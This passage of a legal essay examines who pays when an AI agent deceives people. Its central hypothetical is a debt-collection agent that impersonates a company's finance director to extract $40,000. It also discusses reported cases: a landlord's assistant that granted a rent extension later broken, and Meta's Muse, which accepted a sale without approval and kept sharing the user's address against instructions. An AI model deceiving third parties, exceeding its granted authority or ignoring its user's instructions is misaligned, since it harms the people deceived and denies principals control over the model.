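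The bill protects companies that make general-purpose tools. It covers a product only if the product's main purpose is to make unauthorised replicas of specific people, it has little other commercial use, or the company markets it for making such replicas. Suppliers of other products are not liable, even indirectly, for replicas their customers distribute. Ortiz would therefore have no claim against the laboratory or the software firm under the NO FAKES Act as it stands.

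### England and Denmark

English law has no general right to control the use of one's own image. The Court of Appeal confirmed this in 2015, in the singer Rihanna's case against the retailer Topshop for selling a T-shirt with her photograph on it. Rihanna still won, under the tort of passing off, because buyers were likely to think she had endorsed the shirt. That tort protects the goodwill of a business. Rihanna had a fashion business, but Ortiz has nothing similar.

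English defamation law is stricter on publishers than US law. In *Hulton v. Jones* (1910), a newspaper printed a story about a disreputable churchwarden named Artemus Jones. A real barrister of that name won damages, although the newspaper said it had invented the character. An AI agent that made up a name could defame a real person in the same way. In England, Ortiz wouldn't have to prove carelessness. She would still have to show that the email was defamatory and, under a 2013 law, that it caused or was likely to cause serious harm to her reputation.

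Data protection law may help Ortiz more. Her name and job are personal data, and a company that decides how to use such data must use it fairly and keep it accurate. UK law lets people claim compensation for financial loss and distress when a company breaks these rules. Ortiz wouldn't need to prove that anyone at Brook knew about the email, but Brook could avoid liability by proving that it was not in any way responsible for the harm. EU law gives people a similar claim.

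Denmark plans to go further and give everyone a right over realistic digital imitations of themselves. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reports that the government introduced a bill in October 2026. An earlier draft set a start date of 1 July 2026. The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, now hopes the law will take effect at the new year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). As of 8 October, parliament still had to approve the bill, according to The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026).

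According to *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (European Commission IP Helpdesk, 2026), the earlier draft covered the publication of realistic imitations of a person's physical characteristics, such as appearance or voice. It exempted satire and parody, unless the imitation was misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or interests. The protection would last for 50 years after the person's death, according to the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026). People would enforce it by reporting imitations to online platforms as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act.

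Ortiz would gain little from such a law. A typed email doesn't imitate anyone's appearance or voice, and removing it from a platform wouldn't help once the clerk had paid. Melian Pérez and Herrerías Castro (2026) object to the Danish plan because it puts the new right in the Copyright Act. They argue that copyright exists to encourage creative work and is therefore the wrong way to protect someone's identity. That may be a good reason to move the right to another statute, but the move would not extend it to text.

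In France, it is a criminal offence to distribute AI-generated content that represents a person's image or words without consent, unless it is obvious or clearly stated that the content is artificial. The European Commission's IP Helpdesk describes the offence as limited to visual or audio content. On that reading, it would not cover an email in Ortiz's name.

### Which claims could Ortiz win?

Of the three companies, Ortiz has a good chance of beating only Brook with these claims. In California she should sue Brook for appropriation of identity. The main dispute would be whether the AI agent's email counts as Brook's use of her name. In New York she would have to rely on section 51 and persuade the court that debt collection is a purpose of trade. Even if Brook returned the $40,000 to the customer, Ortiz's claim wouldn't necessarily fail, because Brook had already gained from her name and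 she would still have lost $10,000.

The software firm's liability depends partly on how it charges. If Brook pays a fixed monthly fee, the firm gained nothing extra from the email, and it is hard to say that it used Ortiz's name for its own benefit. If the firm takes a percentage of the money the AI agent collects, it profited directly from the impersonation, and Ortiz has a much better argument. The laboratory's connection to the impersonation is more remote than the firm's. It probably earned a few cents for the text its model processed, and would have earned about the same for an honest email.

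Ortiz would probably have to fall back on a negligence claim against these two companies, and US courts often refuse to award negligence damages for a purely financial loss like hers.

Small changes to the facts would make a large difference to her claims.

| Change to the facts | Effect on the claims |
|---|---|
| The AI agent signs as Ortiz again after she has complained to Brook | Brook now knows about the impersonation, so section 528.5 becomes a realistic claim if she can also prove a harmful purpose |
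| The AI agent phones the clerk in a copy of Ortiz's voice | Appropriation still applies. The ELVIS Act's rule on voices becomes relevant, but Ortiz would have to prove knowledge and show that a private call made her voice available to the public |
| The AI agent posts a fake testimonial from Ortiz on Brook's website | The use is plainly commercial, so section 51 fits well in New York. Section 3344 still requires knowledge |

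## Can there be fraud when no human meant to deceive?

The customer in the Ortiz example paid Brook $40,000 it did not owe, and may be able to recover the money without proving fraud. The law of restitution lets someone who pays by mistake recover the payment from whoever received it, even if the recipient did nothing wrong. Brook would have a defence only in special circumstances, such as if it had innocently spent the money in a way that made repayment unfair.

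Fraud matters when restitution isn't enough. The customer may also want punitive damages, or compensation for the cost of investigating the email. Brook may have gone out of business, and the customer would need a claim other than restitution against the software firm and the laboratory because they never received the $40,000.

Common-law fraud, which English lawyers call deceit, has five elements. The defendant must have made a false statement of fact, known it was false or been reckless about its truth (scienter), and intended the plaintiff to rely on it. The plaintiff must have justifiably relied on it and lost something as a result. The email was false, because Ortiz had not written it or approved the payment. The clerk had good reason to trust an email that appeared to come from the finance director, unless something odd, such as an unfamiliar address, called for a check. The loss is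 obvious. The customer would have difficulty proving scienter and intent, because no human at any of the three companies knew that the email existed.

The leading English case on scienter is *Derry v. Peek* (1889). The directors of a tramway company told investors that it had the right to run steam trams. The company still needed official consent, which the directors expected to get but didn't. The House of Lords held that the directors had not committed fraud, because they honestly believed what they wrote. A false statement is fraudulent only if the person making it knows it is false, doesn't believe it, or doesn't care whether it is true. US courts use much the same test.

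The customer could argue that nobody at Brook believed the email, since nobody had read it. But the test applies to the belief of the person who made the statement, so it assumes that a person made it. A human debt collector who posed as Ortiz would have known that the email was false. When software writes the email, the customer has to base scienter on something other than the writer's knowledge.

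### Attributing the AI agent's purpose to the company

A court could treat the AI agent's behaviour as evidence of intent and attribute that intent to a company. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes that courts use the system's pursuit of goals as a stand-in for intent, its ability to predict outcomes as a stand-in for foresight, and its safety features as a stand-in for care. The court would then map how the humans, companies and AI systems had influenced one another, and divide the blame among the humans and companies.

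In their example, a user asks an AI system for a report on market trends. The system launches other AI agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user's request was too general to show any intent to infringe, and the developer can point to the system's many lawful uses.

In the Ortiz case, the logs might show that the AI agent sent two ordinary reminders, looked up who could approve payments, and then signed as that person. This would be good evidence that the deception was a step towards Brook's goal and not a random error. Gervais and Nay's factors support the same conclusion. But this is evidence of the software's apparent purpose, and the customer would still need a legal rule that treats that purpose as Brook's scienter. Neither proposal is established law.

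A Singapore case on trading software suggests courts may look to a human's state of mind instead. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led automated programs to trade at about 250 times the market price. The Court of Appeal had to decide whether the company that profited knew the price was a mistake, and the majority examined what the company's programmer had known and believed rather than what the program had done. That approach made sense for a program that always gave the same output for the same input, but it works less well for an AI agent that chooses its own steps. If a court applied it to Brook anyway, it would find no scienter, because whoever set up the agent had no impersonation in mind.

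### Recklessness

The customer would have a stronger fraud claim if Brook had been warned. Suppose three other customers had already complained that the AI agent was signing emails as their employees, and Brook left it running because it was collecting a lot of money. Brook would then have been sending emails knowing that some were false and not caring which. That is close to the third kind of fraud in *Derry v. Peek*, and a court could find fraud on this basis without deciding anything about the software's state of mind.

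General knowledge that AI agents sometimes deceive people is much weaker evidence of recklessness than a specific warning, because recklessness in fraud is about the truth of particular statements. The closer the warning is to the lie that followed, the stronger the claim. Anyone who has read the UK AI Security Institute's account of fake identities has the general knowledge. If that were enough, almost every business using an AI agent would risk a fraud claim whenever the agent said something false.

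The software firm would have the knowledge that Brook lacked if its own tests had shown the product impersonating customers' staff when invoices went unpaid, and it sold the product anyway. The customer would still have to show that the email was in some sense the firm's statement, which is difficult when the email went out on Brook's behalf.

Criminal cases give some idea of how much warning might be needed, although prosecutors face a higher standard of proof than the customer would. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* compares two. In *People v. Knoller*, the owner of two dangerous dogs had received repeated warnings, and there had been about 30 incidents, before the dogs killed a neighbour and a jury convicted her. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto fuel-tank fire. They argued that executives knew of the design flaw and chose to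 save money, but the jury acquitted the company.

If liability for fraud depends on what a company knew, companies have a reason not to monitor their AI agents. Brook, for example, could avoid learning of any deception by never reading its agent's emails. Courts can partly address this through the doctrine of wilful blindness, which treats people who deliberately avoid learning a fact much as if they knew it. But the doctrine doesn't cover a company that never thought to check, because carelessness alone isn't fraud.

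### Ayres and Balkin's objective standards

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, would not make liability in these cases depend on intent. Their 2024 essay *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* starts from the worry that companies could escape any law that requires intent by using software, which has none. They argue that nobody should owe a lower duty of care because they replaced a human with an AI program.

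Their solution is to hold AI programs, and in practice the people and companies behind them, to objective standards, which don't depend on what anyone was thinking. A court could presume that an actor intends the reasonably foreseeable consequences of what it does. Or it could drop intent altogether and require reasonable care or impose strict liability.

Ayres and Balkin defend this by looking at why the law requires intent. In defamation, for example, the requirement protects journalists who might otherwise be too afraid of lawsuits to discuss public affairs. An AI program has no freedom of speech to lose and cannot be frightened, so they would compare a defamatory program to a badly designed product.

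Their main examples are defamation and copyright, so applying the idea to fraud takes some guesswork. Under the presumption, the customer would argue that impersonation was a foreseeable result of telling an AI agent to collect a disputed debt and letting it write to anyone under any name. Under a duty of care, the customer would point to precautions such as locking the sender's name or having an employee approve unusual messages. Either approach could make Brook pay the $40,000 even though no human lied.

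Ayres and Balkin's argument makes fraud resemble negligence but keeps the consequences of fraud. A defendant who commits fraud can face punitive damages, usually can't reduce the award by pointing to the victim's carelessness, and may not be able to escape the debt in bankruptcy. Those consequences are easier to justify for a liar than for a company that configured its email badly. The argument is more convincing as a reason to compensate the customer than as a reason to call Brook a fraudster, and courts already have a tort that allows roughly that kind of compensation without a finding of fraud.

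### Negligent misrepresentation

Negligent misrepresentation, the basis for *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, doesn't require that anyone knew the information was false. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement, the defendant must have had a financial interest in the transaction and supplied the information to guide others in their business. Just Security points out that the tribunal in *Moffatt* held the airline liable without relying on vicarious liability, so Brook's customer could try the same argument.

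The customer would have to show that the email was information Brook supplied and that Brook took too little care over it. Brook could reply, as it would to Ortiz, that it bought a reputable product. It could also blame the clerk for not phoning Ortiz, and in many states a court that agreed would reduce the award.

The economic loss rule is a further obstacle. US courts often apply it to refuse negligence damages for purely financial losses like Ortiz's. One reason for the rule is that a single careless act can cause financial losses to an unlimited number of people. Negligent misrepresentation is an exception, but it protects only the fairly small group of people the defendant meant the information to guide, or knew that someone else meant it to guide. The software firm and the laboratory supplied software to Brook, not payment information to the customer, so the exception probably doesn't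 apply to them.

The other reason is that businesses can divide risks between themselves by contract. Some states therefore refuse negligence claims, including negligent misrepresentation, when the loss arises from a contract between the parties. Brook would argue that a dispute over an invoice belongs in contract law. The customer would reply that businesses don't negotiate over the risk of forged approvals. Courts differ on this, and the customer could lose even if Brook was plainly careless.

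Fraud claims more often survive the economic loss rule. In *Robinson Helicopter v. Dana* (2004), the California Supreme Court allowed a helicopter manufacturer to sue over a supplier's false certificates for clutch parts, although its losses were financial and the two companies had a contract. The court reasoned that the lies were a separate wrong from the breach of contract. So the customer may again have to prove scienter to take the claim outside the rule.

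English law makes the claim easier when the false statement led to a contract. Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, a party whose false statement persuades someone to sign a contract with it must pay damages unless it proves that it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. The customer here only paid an invoice, but if the AI agent's lie had led the customer to sign a new contract with Brook, the burden of proof would have shifted to Brook.

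### Criminal fraud and identity theft

A prosecutor would have a harder time than the customer. Just Security explains that most crimes require both a wrongful act and a guilty state of mind, and the AI agent's independence makes it difficult to find one person who had both. Federal wire fraud requires an intent to defraud. The main federal identity-theft offences require the defendant to have knowingly used another person's identifying details. In *Flores-Figueroa v. United States* (2009), the Supreme Court held that aggravated identity theft also requires knowing that the details belong to a real person. Nobody at Brook knew that the AI agent had used Ortiz's name.

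Companies can normally commit crimes only through people. The Supreme Court held in 1909 that a company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits in the course of the job and partly for the company's benefit. Just Security expects prosecutors to try extending this rule to AI agents. Until a court accepts that, Brook can be guilty only if one of its employees committed the crime.

Prosecutors have been cautious about developers too. When a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, they found "no basis for criminal liability" against the company. They charged the backup driver, who had been watching a streaming service.

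Charging the software firm or the laboratory with aiding fraud would be harder still, because someone who aids a crime must intend it to succeed. Just Security contrasts Backpage, whose staff edited prostitution advertisements to get them past moderation, with FedEx, which kept shipping for online pharmacies despite warnings that they were illegal. A jury convicted three Backpage officers, and two more pleaded guilty. The Justice Department dropped its case against FedEx four days into the trial. A laboratory that sells the same general-purpose model to everyone looks much more like FedEx than Backpage.

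In August 2025, Matthew Galeotti, then the acting head of the Justice Department's criminal division, said in a speech that developers of "neutral tools" who have no criminal intent should generally not be held responsible for someone else's misuse. He was talking about digital assets but described the law as technology-neutral. The speech set out enforcement policy, which a later official could change, but the intent requirement is law.

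The innocent-agent doctrine helps when a human did plan the crime. Someone who tricks a child into carrying stolen goods, or gets an unsuspecting colleague to post a fraudulent letter, is as guilty as if they had done it themselves. Mukherjee and Chang draw on this doctrine. If a Brook manager had told the AI agent to pose as Ortiz, the manager could not escape guilt by blaming the software. The same might be true if the manager had deliberately given a vaguer instruction, knowing that the agent would respond by impersonating her. But the doctrine only connects a person's criminal intent to an act that someone or something else carried out, so it doesn't help when no human had that intent.

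Hacking law has a similar gap. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, requires a person to have accessed a computer intentionally. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee in autumn 2026 that civil and criminal hacking laws are poorly suited to AI agents. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that Ohm still rejects the idea that AI agents act independently of their creators.

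Since September 2025, large companies in England can be guilty of failing to prevent fraud. A company commits this offence if an employee, legal agent or other person working for it commits fraud to benefit it, unless the company had reasonable anti-fraud procedures. No manager needs to have known about the fraud. But some person must have committed it, so the offence doesn't cover the Ortiz email.

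Brook's position would change if its managers learned that the customer owed nothing and decided to keep the $40,000 anyway. The customer could then point to a dishonest choice by a human. In England, keeping money received by mistake can be theft if the recipient has a duty to return it.

### Deception without intent

Consumer protection law is more useful here because it doesn't usually require intent. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decisions. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the ban, doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. It also treats small businesses as consumers, so Brook's customer might count as one.

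Only the FTC, not the customer, can sue under Section 5. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court limited the agency's power to win refunds. The agency can get money back for victims more easily when a company has broken one of the FTC's detailed rules.

One of those rules, the FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024), is binding law and prohibits posing as a government body, a business, or one of their officials or agents. Its definition of a business officer includes employees. The rule therefore probably covers the Ortiz email, which falsely claimed to come from a company's finance director, at least if her employer provides goods or services.

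The rule doesn't require the impersonator to know what it is doing. PRIA's *FTC Eyes 'Knowingly' Clause to Crack Down on Impersonation Scams* describes a petition asking the FTC to add that requirement, which would make little sense if the rule already had it. The FTC could therefore seek a refund of the $40,000 from Brook without showing that any human lied. To get civil penalties, though, the FTC has to show that the company knew, or should be taken to have known, that the rule prohibited what it did.

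The FTC may not pursue a case over one $40,000 payment. It is more likely to act against a company whose AI agent has deceived hundreds of customers. According to Newsroom America, the FTC says it has won more than $80 million for consumers since the rule took effect in 2024.

The rule doesn't cover an AI agent that poses as a private individual, for example by writing to someone as his sister. The FTC proposed extending it to individuals in March 2024. It also proposed making suppliers liable if they knew or had reason to know that someone would use their products for illegal impersonation, which could have affected AI developers. By December it had dropped the supplier provision "at this time", according to a Federal Register notice (2024). The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had opposed that provision but supported protecting individuals.

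The FTC held a hearing on the remaining proposal on 17 January 2025. The timeline in Truth in Advertising's *FTC Impersonation Scams Rule Comments* lists no later step, and the rule still had its original title in September 2026, so the extension appears to be only a proposal. The FTC maintains that Section 5 already prohibits deceptive impersonation of individuals. If so, the extension would mainly make refunds and penalties easier to win.

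In September 2026, the FTC (2026) asked the public whether it should also update the rule to deal with online platforms. MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads* (2026) describes the concern as search engines, social networks and marketplaces profiting from impersonators' ads. The consultation is at an early stage and doesn't appear to be about AI developers.

State law lets the customer itself sue. Most states have consumer protection statutes, although some protect only people who buy things for personal use. California's Unfair Competition Law lets anyone who has lost money through an unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice sue to get it back. "Fraudulent" here means likely to deceive the public, and the plaintiff doesn't have to prove intent. One email to one clerk may not count as deceiving the public, but the customer could argue that breaking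 the FTC's rule made the practice unlawful. The customer could recover the $40,000 this way, but not punitive damages.

### Andrew Ferguson and the FTC's inquiry

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has said that companies shouldn't be able to blame "rogue" AI. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, he promised to resist "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". He said that when a tool does what someone tells it to do, nobody asks what to do about the tool. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that Ferguson thinks companies' own records have shown supposedly uncontrolled systems doing what they were told.

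Ferguson's comparison covers less than it seems to, because it works best when a human gave the instruction that caused the harm. Brook told its AI agent to collect a debt, but nobody told it to pose as Ortiz. Ferguson could still say that Brook chose to give the agent access to email and must accept the results, which would be consistent with his dislike of treating software as an independent actor.

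Ferguson has been more protective of suppliers. In 2024, the FTC took action against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake consumer reviews. Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented, arguing that a company isn't liable just because other people could use its general-purpose product to deceive. As Brinsa describes his view, a supplier is liable when it knows or has reason to know that the recipient will use the product to break the law. The FTC cancelled its order against Rytr in December 2025, with Ferguson as chairman.

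The two positions are compatible. A company that runs an AI agent would be responsible for what the agent does, and a company that supplied the model would be responsible only if it had enough warning. Under that approach, the FTC could pursue Brook for the $40,000 and would probably leave the laboratory alone. But Ferguson's speech and dissent are not binding law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House would rather rely on lawsuits than new rules, while experts doubt that existing US law covers rogue AI agents.

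The FTC is also investigating AI laboratories in an industry-wide inquiry, which a senior official announced on 30 September 2026. Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* calls it the first official US enforcement action to examine rogue AI agents. On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents, as a spokesperson confirmed in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Curi's (2026) *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* reports that each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. The FTC also plans to make executives testify.

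The companies must by law respond to these demands, but an investigation doesn't establish that anyone broke the law. The request for marketing materials suggests one case the FTC could bring without settling who is responsible for an AI agent's lies. On the day he dissented in Rytr, Ferguson supported a case against DoNotPay for misleading consumers about what its AI could do. If the laboratory had advertised that its model would never impersonate a real person, humans would have made that claim, and the FTC could pursue the laboratory for it. That might get Brook some of its money back, but the customer, which never saw the advertisement, would still have to recover its $40,000 from Brook.

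## When does agency law make the deployer or user pay?

Brook used software to do a debt collector's job. If the collector that posed as Dana Ortiz had instead been a human at Brook, Brook would probably be vicariously liable to both her and the customer, and neither would have to prove that a manager knew or was careless. That result comes from agency law, which determines when a legal agent's words bind the principal and when the principal pays for the legal agent's wrongs.

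### Can software be a legal agent?

Many US courts follow the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006). Under section 1.01, agency arises when one person agrees that another will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other person consents. Both must be legal persons, so a computer program can be neither a principal nor a legal agent (section 1.04, comment e). Kleinberger's textbook (2011) likewise states that a machine or computer program "cannot be an agent".

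A court could treat the AI agent as a tool of whoever operates it. In *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, DeMott compares a program that makes deals to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. If the program malfunctions unexpectedly, its user is in the same position under agency law as the owner of any other faulty tool. Her view carries weight because she was the Restatement's reporter, or chief drafter, as the American Law Institute notes.

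The tool view helps Ortiz's claim for appropriation of identity, which depends on whether the email was Brook's use of her name. If the AI agent is a tool like a typewriter, Brook used her name. The view helps the customer's fraud claim much less, because it makes the email Brook's act but doesn't establish scienter, the state of mind that fraud requires.

Statutes on electronic transactions also treat programs as tools. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, whose official commentary describes an "electronic agent" as a machine that serves the person using it. The drafters assumed in 1999 that such programs would do only what they were programmed to do, but they foresaw software that could learn and write its own instructions, and left courts free to adapt. The federal E-SIGN Act protects a contract made through an electronic agent if the program's action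 is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Baker McKenzie points out that this leaves courts to decide when attribution is appropriate. Brook can therefore make a contract through its AI agent, but the statutes don't settle whether a forged approval is Brook's act.

DeMott had in mind a program that makes deals within constraints written into its code. Brook's AI agent chose to impersonate someone, so a court might find the comparison to a fax machine unconvincing. It could instead apply agency rules by analogy and treat the AI agent as if it were Brook's employee. Gervais and Nay favour a similar approach.

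To apply the analogy, a court would have to put software in the position of an employee and then treat the email as a tort that the software committed. The second step is easier for appropriation, which doesn't require any particular state of mind, than for fraud, so the analogy would help Ortiz more than the customer.

### Who would the principal be?

Inyoung Cheong and co-authors argue in *Agents Aren't Agents* that AI agents fit agency law badly. A human agent normally answers to one principal, but several parties steer an AI agent: the company that trains the model, the company that hosts it, the company that adds prompts and tools, and the user who sets the task. The AI agent can't be loyal to the user alone, because the provider's safety instructions override the user's. Agency law also relies on human agents' fear of losing money or reputation, and software has neither to lose. Kolt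 (2026) similarly doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on AI agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale.

Most of these objections concern the user's relationship with the AI agent. Ortiz is a third party, so the AI agent's loyalty to Brook makes no difference to her. If anything, it pursued Brook's goal too single-mindedly. *Agents Aren't Agents* itself describes protecting third parties as a major and often overlooked aim of agency law. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) finds that computer science has given too little thought to these third parties. Vicarious liability also doesn't depend on the employee fearing a lawsuit, because the employer has to pay, and Brook has money to lose.

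The uncertainty about who the principal is matters more, because Ortiz needs to know whom to sue. The English case *Mersey Docks v. Coggins & Griffith* (1947) suggests one way to resolve it. A harbour authority hired out a crane with its driver, who negligently injured a man. The hirer could tell the driver what to move but not how to work the crane, and the House of Lords held that the authority was still liable as his employer. Brook resembles the hirer if it only names the debts and the software firm controls how the AI agent collects them. If Brook also decides whom the AI agent may email and under what names, it has much more of an employer's control.

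Cheong and co-authors find only one arrangement plausible, in which the company providing the AI service is the legal agent and takes full responsibility for what its software does. For example, if a literary agency called LitAI used AI agents to pitch novels, LitAI, not the software, would be the novelist's legal agent.

In Ortiz's case, this avoids the problem with comment e, because the software firm is a company and can be a legal agent. But Brook might then escape vicarious liability. Under section 7.07 of the Restatement, an employee is a legal agent whose principal controls, or has the right to control, how the work is done. A supplier that runs its own product for many customers looks more like an independent contractor, and principals usually don't pay for an independent contractor's torts. Ortiz would then have to show that the software firm had itself committed a tort.

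### *Mobley v. Workday*

A federal court in California has let a plaintiff sue a software supplier as its customers' legal agent. Derek Mobley alleged that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment platform without success, and that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. In July 2024 the court let his main discrimination claims proceed on the theory that employers had delegated part of their hiring, including rejecting candidates, to Workday.

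In the Workday case, the defendant and alleged legal agent was Workday, a company, so the ruling doesn't contradict the rule that software can't be a legal agent. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit blurs the distinction between the company and its software when it summarises the court as reasoning that Workday's AI tools could function as the employer's agent.

The Workday decision would help Ortiz only a little. Federal employment discrimination statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents, but no comparable wording extends Brook's tort liability to the software firm. The court also ruled only on whether the case could continue, not on whether Workday had discriminated. Still, when customers have given a supplier a job that people used to do, the decision makes it harder for the supplier to argue that it only sells tools.

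### What did Brook authorise?

A legal agent has actual authority to do something when it reasonably believes, based on what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants it done. Section 2.02 of the Restatement extends this to acts that the principal's instructions imply. In Open Casebook's example, a person asked to repair a car's brakes hardly needs separate permission to turn a wrench, but the job would not authorize them to open a laboratory to develop new braking technology.

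Software doesn't hold reasonable beliefs, so a court using the analogy would probably ask what a sensible person would have understood from the same instructions. A debt collector whose employer told him to get an invoice paid wouldn't think he was allowed to forge the finance director's approval, so Brook probably didn't authorise the email.

Brook's behaviour could change that. Frankfurt Kurnit suggests that a user's commands and settings may be evidence of express authority, and that authority may be implied if the user has repeatedly let the AI agent do the same type of task. Suppose Brook's credit manager had read earlier emails that the AI agent wrote in customers' names and had not objected. A human collector in the AI agent's place could take that as approval, and Brook would struggle to argue that its software had acted without authority.

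### Why the email doesn't bind Ortiz

Under the doctrine of apparent authority in section 2.03, a legal agent can bind a principal without permission if a third party reasonably believes the principal gave permission and that belief is traceable to the principal's own conduct.

Suppose Brook's AI agent had also ordered $5,000 of accounting software in Ortiz's name. Neither Ortiz nor her employer would have to pay, even if the seller reasonably believed the order was real, because that belief would come from the AI agent's impersonation and not from anything Ortiz or her employer did. For the same reason, Brook can't justify keeping the $40,000 by saying that the customer's finance director approved the payment.

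A US court applied this rule to email in *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express* (2006), which DeMott describes. Recovery Express had given an email address on its domain to Albert Arillotta, who shared its office but had no formal position at the company. He bought old railcars from CSX with a cheque for $115,757.36, which bounced. The court refused to make Recovery Express pay, because an email address alone doesn't show that its holder can commit the company. Otherwise a night watchman with company email could commit it to the same contracts as its president. Ortiz's position is stronger than Recovery Express's because she gave the AI agent nothing.

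Ortiz could still lose this protection by staying silent. Section 2.05 can make someone liable if they carelessly cause a false belief about who is acting for them, or if they know that others hold such a belief and might act on it but don't take reasonable steps to correct it. If Ortiz discovered that the AI agent was placing orders as her and told nobody, a seller who then shipped goods might have a claim against her. Complaining only to Brook might not be enough, so she should also warn the businesses likely to receive the emails.

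### The Colony Townhome eviction

Apparent authority fits much better when an AI agent writes in its own user's name, and a tenant in Raleigh, North Carolina, may soon test it. Laura Mack owed Colony Townhome Apartments $3,934.17 in rent. *Woman Evicted After Landlord’s AI Assistant Allegedly Said She Could Delay $3,934* (DRMahfouz, 2026) reports that she received an email on 8 November 2026 asking when she could pay. She proposed the end of the month and received a reply that 30 November "works". An eviction notice arrived on 16 November, and she lost her home three days later.

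Mack says a leasing agent told her that the complex's AI assistant, Olivia, had granted the extension by mistake. Colony Townhome hasn't publicly confirmed this. Landymore (2026) recounts in *Landlord’s AI Makes Rent Deal With Woman, Actual Landlord Breaks Deal*, based on reporting by the local broadcaster WRAL, that the emails mentioned a hole in her bathroom ceiling and carried the complex's name. They lacked the usual notice that an AI had written them, and Mack thought she was writing to someone in the office.

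Her claim probably doesn't depend on her false belief that she was dealing with a human. According to Landymore, the landlord had told residents in December 2025 that the AI agent could handle questions about rent and maintenance. Such an announcement by a principal can create apparent authority, and the emails came under the landlord's own name.

Colony Townhome could reply that answering questions about rent is different from changing the due date, just as the watchman's email address doesn't authorize him to buy railcars. It could also argue that Mack gave nothing in return for the extra time, or point to the lease if it allows changes only in a signed document. Mack could answer that she relied on the new date and stopped looking for another way to pay. A landlord who encourages a tenant to rely on a later deadline can sometimes lose the right to enforce the earlier one.

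*Woman Evicted Due To Rent Agreement Made By AI Chatbot* (Hill, 2026) reports that Mack has asked a court to reverse the eviction and was still fighting it on 2 December. State senator Jim Burgin has tried for three years to pass a bill requiring businesses to disclose when people are communicating with an AI. He told WRAL that notification and liability are separate issues. Mack would have known from a label on the email that software wrote it, but not whether the landlord had to honour it.

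### Muse and the keyboard

In September 2026 Matt Robb, a Toronto technology reviewer, let Meta's AI agent Muse run his Facebook Marketplace listing for a used keyboard. Muse agreed to a sale, shared Robb's address and wrote "Yep, I'm here!" from his account, but Robb wasn't home when the buyer arrived outside his building late one evening (Sataua, 2026, *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house*).

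Robb had permitted some of this. Chatbots Behaving Badly, a blog by Markus Brinsa, reports that Robb had entered his address as the pickup location, asked for replies that sounded "human" and chosen "Allow Always" when Muse requested permission to run the listing. He thought this permission covered routine messages. He expected Muse to check with him before accepting an offer, but it accepted CA$10 for a keyboard he had listed at CA$15.

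Meta describes Muse's usual behavior differently. According to Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*, David Singleton of the Muse team said that in similar cases the company had investigated, Muse had followed direct instructions and correctly asked for permission. Robb replied that Muse hadn't asked him about the sale until the buyer had already arrived. Singleton's remark is weak evidence about this case because he was describing earlier ones.

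Ontario's courts would apply Canadian law, but its rules on authority are similar. Robb might be able to show that he never gave actual authority for the CA$10 sale. The buyer would still have a good argument from apparent authority, since Robb had handed his account to Muse and nothing in the messages suggested that anyone but Robb was writing. The buyer could perhaps have insisted on getting the keyboard at that price, but his losses were small, and he and Robb eventually made amends.

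According to Chatbots Behaving Badly, Robb later told Muse to stop sharing his address, but Muse shared it again when he tested the instruction with friends. Under section 3.11 of the Restatement, withdrawing actual authority doesn't automatically end apparent authority. An instruction that only the AI agent can see gives a buyer no warning, so the user may have to disconnect the account to be safe.

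Robb might also have a complaint against Meta, which both developed and deployed Muse. If Meta were his legal agent, as LitAI would be for its authors, section 8.09 would require Meta to stay within its authority and follow his lawful instructions. But under the classification in *Agents Aren't Agents*, there is no agency at all when software writes under the user's own name, as Muse did. The paper also warns that providers often use their terms of service to send disputes to arbitration and cap what they owe.

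### Was the impersonation a frolic?

The Ortiz email is harder than these two disputes because it was sent in a stranger's name. The customer and Ortiz want Brook to pay for a wrong rather than keep a promise. Section 7.03 of the Restatement lists the ways a principal can become liable for a wrong, and sections 7.04 to 7.08 give the details.

| Section | When the principal pays | The Ortiz email, if a court applied the rule by analogy |
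|---|---|---|
| 7.04 | The principal authorised the conduct or ratified it afterwards | Weak at first, but stronger if Brook knowingly keeps the money |
| 7.05 | The principal was careless in choosing, training or supervising the legal agent | Depends on which precautions Brook skipped |
| 7.06 | The principal had a duty to protect someone and delegated it to another, who failed | Weak. Brook had no special duty to protect Ortiz |
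| 7.07 | An employee committed a tort within the scope of employment | Fairly strong, because the email served the assigned task |
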